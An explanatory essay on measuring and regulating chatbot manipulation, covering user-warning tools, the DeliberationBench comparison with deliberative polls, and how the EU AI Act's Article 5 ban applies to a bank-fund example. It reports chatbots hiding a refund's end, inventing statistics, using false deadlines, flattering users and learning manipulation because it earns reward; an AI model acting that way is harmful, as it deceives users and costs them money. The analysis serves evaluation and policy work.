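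Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs little more than chance would predict, with scores of 0.01 to 0.11. DeepMind's automated judge of manipulative cues also did poorly on difficult examples. Better software may not be enough, because a classifier has no settled answer to learn if people disagree about which replies are manipulative.

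DISARM may also miss an omission, such as silence about the end of F's refund, because there is no phrase to highlight.

Warnings didn't make most people confront the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, about 40% showed no resistance, 28% disputed the chatbot's claims and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), though they may simply have been easier to convince. Smith and colleagues suggest that an interface could help users ask for the other side. They also worry that it could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

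### Comparing a model with a deliberating public

Evaluators can also study how a model changes opinions overall, rather than looking at individual tactics. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compare these changes with the effects of deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Hewitt and colleagues worry about influence that is politically biased, unconnected to the truth or a threat to people's autonomy, and argue that deliberative polls minimise all three.

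Their measure has three steps:

1. For each of 65 policy proposals, find how much average support changed in deliberative polls held in the US between 2019 and 2023.
2. Ask other people to discuss the same proposals with a language model, and measure the average change in support for each.
3. Check whether the proposals that gained most support in the polls also gained most in the conversations.

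The experiment involved 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. The changes matched those in the polls to a statistically significant extent for proposals on both US politics (p = 0.02) and how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). A control group that talked to the models about travel showed no significant match, but it was only a third the size of the other group, so this is weak evidence that the two groups differed.

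The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they haven't tested this explanation.

The main objection is that a chatbot could lead people to the same opinions as a deliberating group by unfair means. Suppose deliberation raises support for a proposal by 0.6 points. One chatbot might produce the same rise by explaining the proposal, and another by inventing a statistic. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results can come from different mechanisms, and advise against using the benchmark as a training target. They call it procedural because a fair process determines which way opinions should move. But that process took place in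 the polls, and the benchmark measures only the results of the conversations.

A correlation also doesn't measure how far people moved. If deliberation changed support for three proposals by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and a chatbot changed it by 1, 2 and 3 points, the correlation would be perfect. A model may also differ from a poll for a good reason, for instance because it mentions facts that have emerged since. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one, and treat those that benefit the model's maker as especially worrying.

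A regulator could adapt the method to the fund case by giving a panel of customers the full terms of F and G, letting them question independent advisers and recording how many chose F. If a much larger share of the chatbot's customers chose F, the regulator would have reason to investigate, even if no message contained a recognisable tactic. This could reveal the omission of the refund, which the graph of presented arguments and DISARM would probably miss. It wouldn't reveal a false deadline that hurried customers into F when F was the better buy.

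### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
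3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

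In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban requires both process harm and outcome harm. The manipulation doesn't have to be covert, since the guidelines include techniques that people notice but can't resist. It doesn't have to be intended either, so a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it more reward in training can fall under the ban. Incidental false statements generally don't, provided the company has warned users about them and built in suitable safeguards.

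The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and note that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead. A chatbot that has information that the refund has ended but says only that the bank launched one in the spring could therefore be using a deceptive technique. It is less clear whether saying nothing would count.

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the people affected are. But it also says the effects on individuals must always be significant. A bank whose chatbot cost a million customers £250 each might therefore not have broken Article 5, even though they lost £250 million altogether. EU consumer law, which still applies, may be more useful here, because its test is whether a misleading practice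 is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy.

Krook (2025) raises a similar problem with psychological harm in *Manipulation and the AI Act*. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from harming someone by reinforcing their low mood over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. It would be hard to identify which technique or decision caused the harm.

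The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The ban has applied since February 2025, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reported no known formal enforcement of any Article 5 prohibition as of April 2026, so there was not yet a record from which to judge whether the ban works.

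*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August, including the duty to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. This duty is unlikely to prevent much manipulation, since the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study knew that their adviser was a chatbot and still chose the worse fund it recommended. Krook cites evidence that such disclosure can even deepen users' trust.

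### Harmful results and manipulative methods

The table compares Article 5, which requires both a prohibited technique and significant harm, with two simpler rules that lawmakers could have written. The first would ban any influence that leaves people significantly worse off, and the second would ban a list of tactics, including deception and guilt trips, whatever their effect.

| Case | Ban on harmful results | Ban on listed tactics | Article 5 |
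|---|---|---|---|
| A false deadline hurries a customer into F, which is the better buy | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| A chatbot hides the end of the refund, and the customer loses £250 | Probably allowed | Banned, if omissions count | Probably allowed |
| A chatbot sells a fraudulent product that costs someone their savings | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A chatbot explains a fund's risks fairly, and the customer invests everything and loses it | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
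| A smoker asks a chatbot to make her feel guilty whenever she wants a cigarette | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

A rule based only on results would treat identical conduct differently. If the stakes had been high enough, it would have banned Greubel and colleagues' chatbots only when they promoted the worse fund, even though all the chatbots had the same instructions. It would also punish a fair adviser for a client's reckless decision. Article 5 avoids this by applying only to systems that use a prohibited technique.

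A ban on specific tactics can prohibit harmless behaviour, especially if the list is long. Al Anaissy and colleagues say that manipulation can happen when a chatbot expresses emotions, including encouragement. A rule based on their list could stop a health service's chatbot from congratulating a patient on finishing a course of antibiotics. Recital 29 of the AI Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, partly addresses this problem. It protects lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent, and says that legitimate advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

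An exception for consent would also protect the smoker, who chose the guilt trips and can stop them. It shouldn't protect the bank if the customer only ticked a box agreeing to "personalised persuasion", because she would not have agreed to the chatbot hiding the end of the refund. A high threshold of harm is reasonable for a ban that carries such large fines. For smaller losses, a narrower rule could require a bank to correct any false or misleading impression about its terms before the customer signs, whether or not she would lose money. An inspector could enforce this by comparing transcripts with the bank's records.
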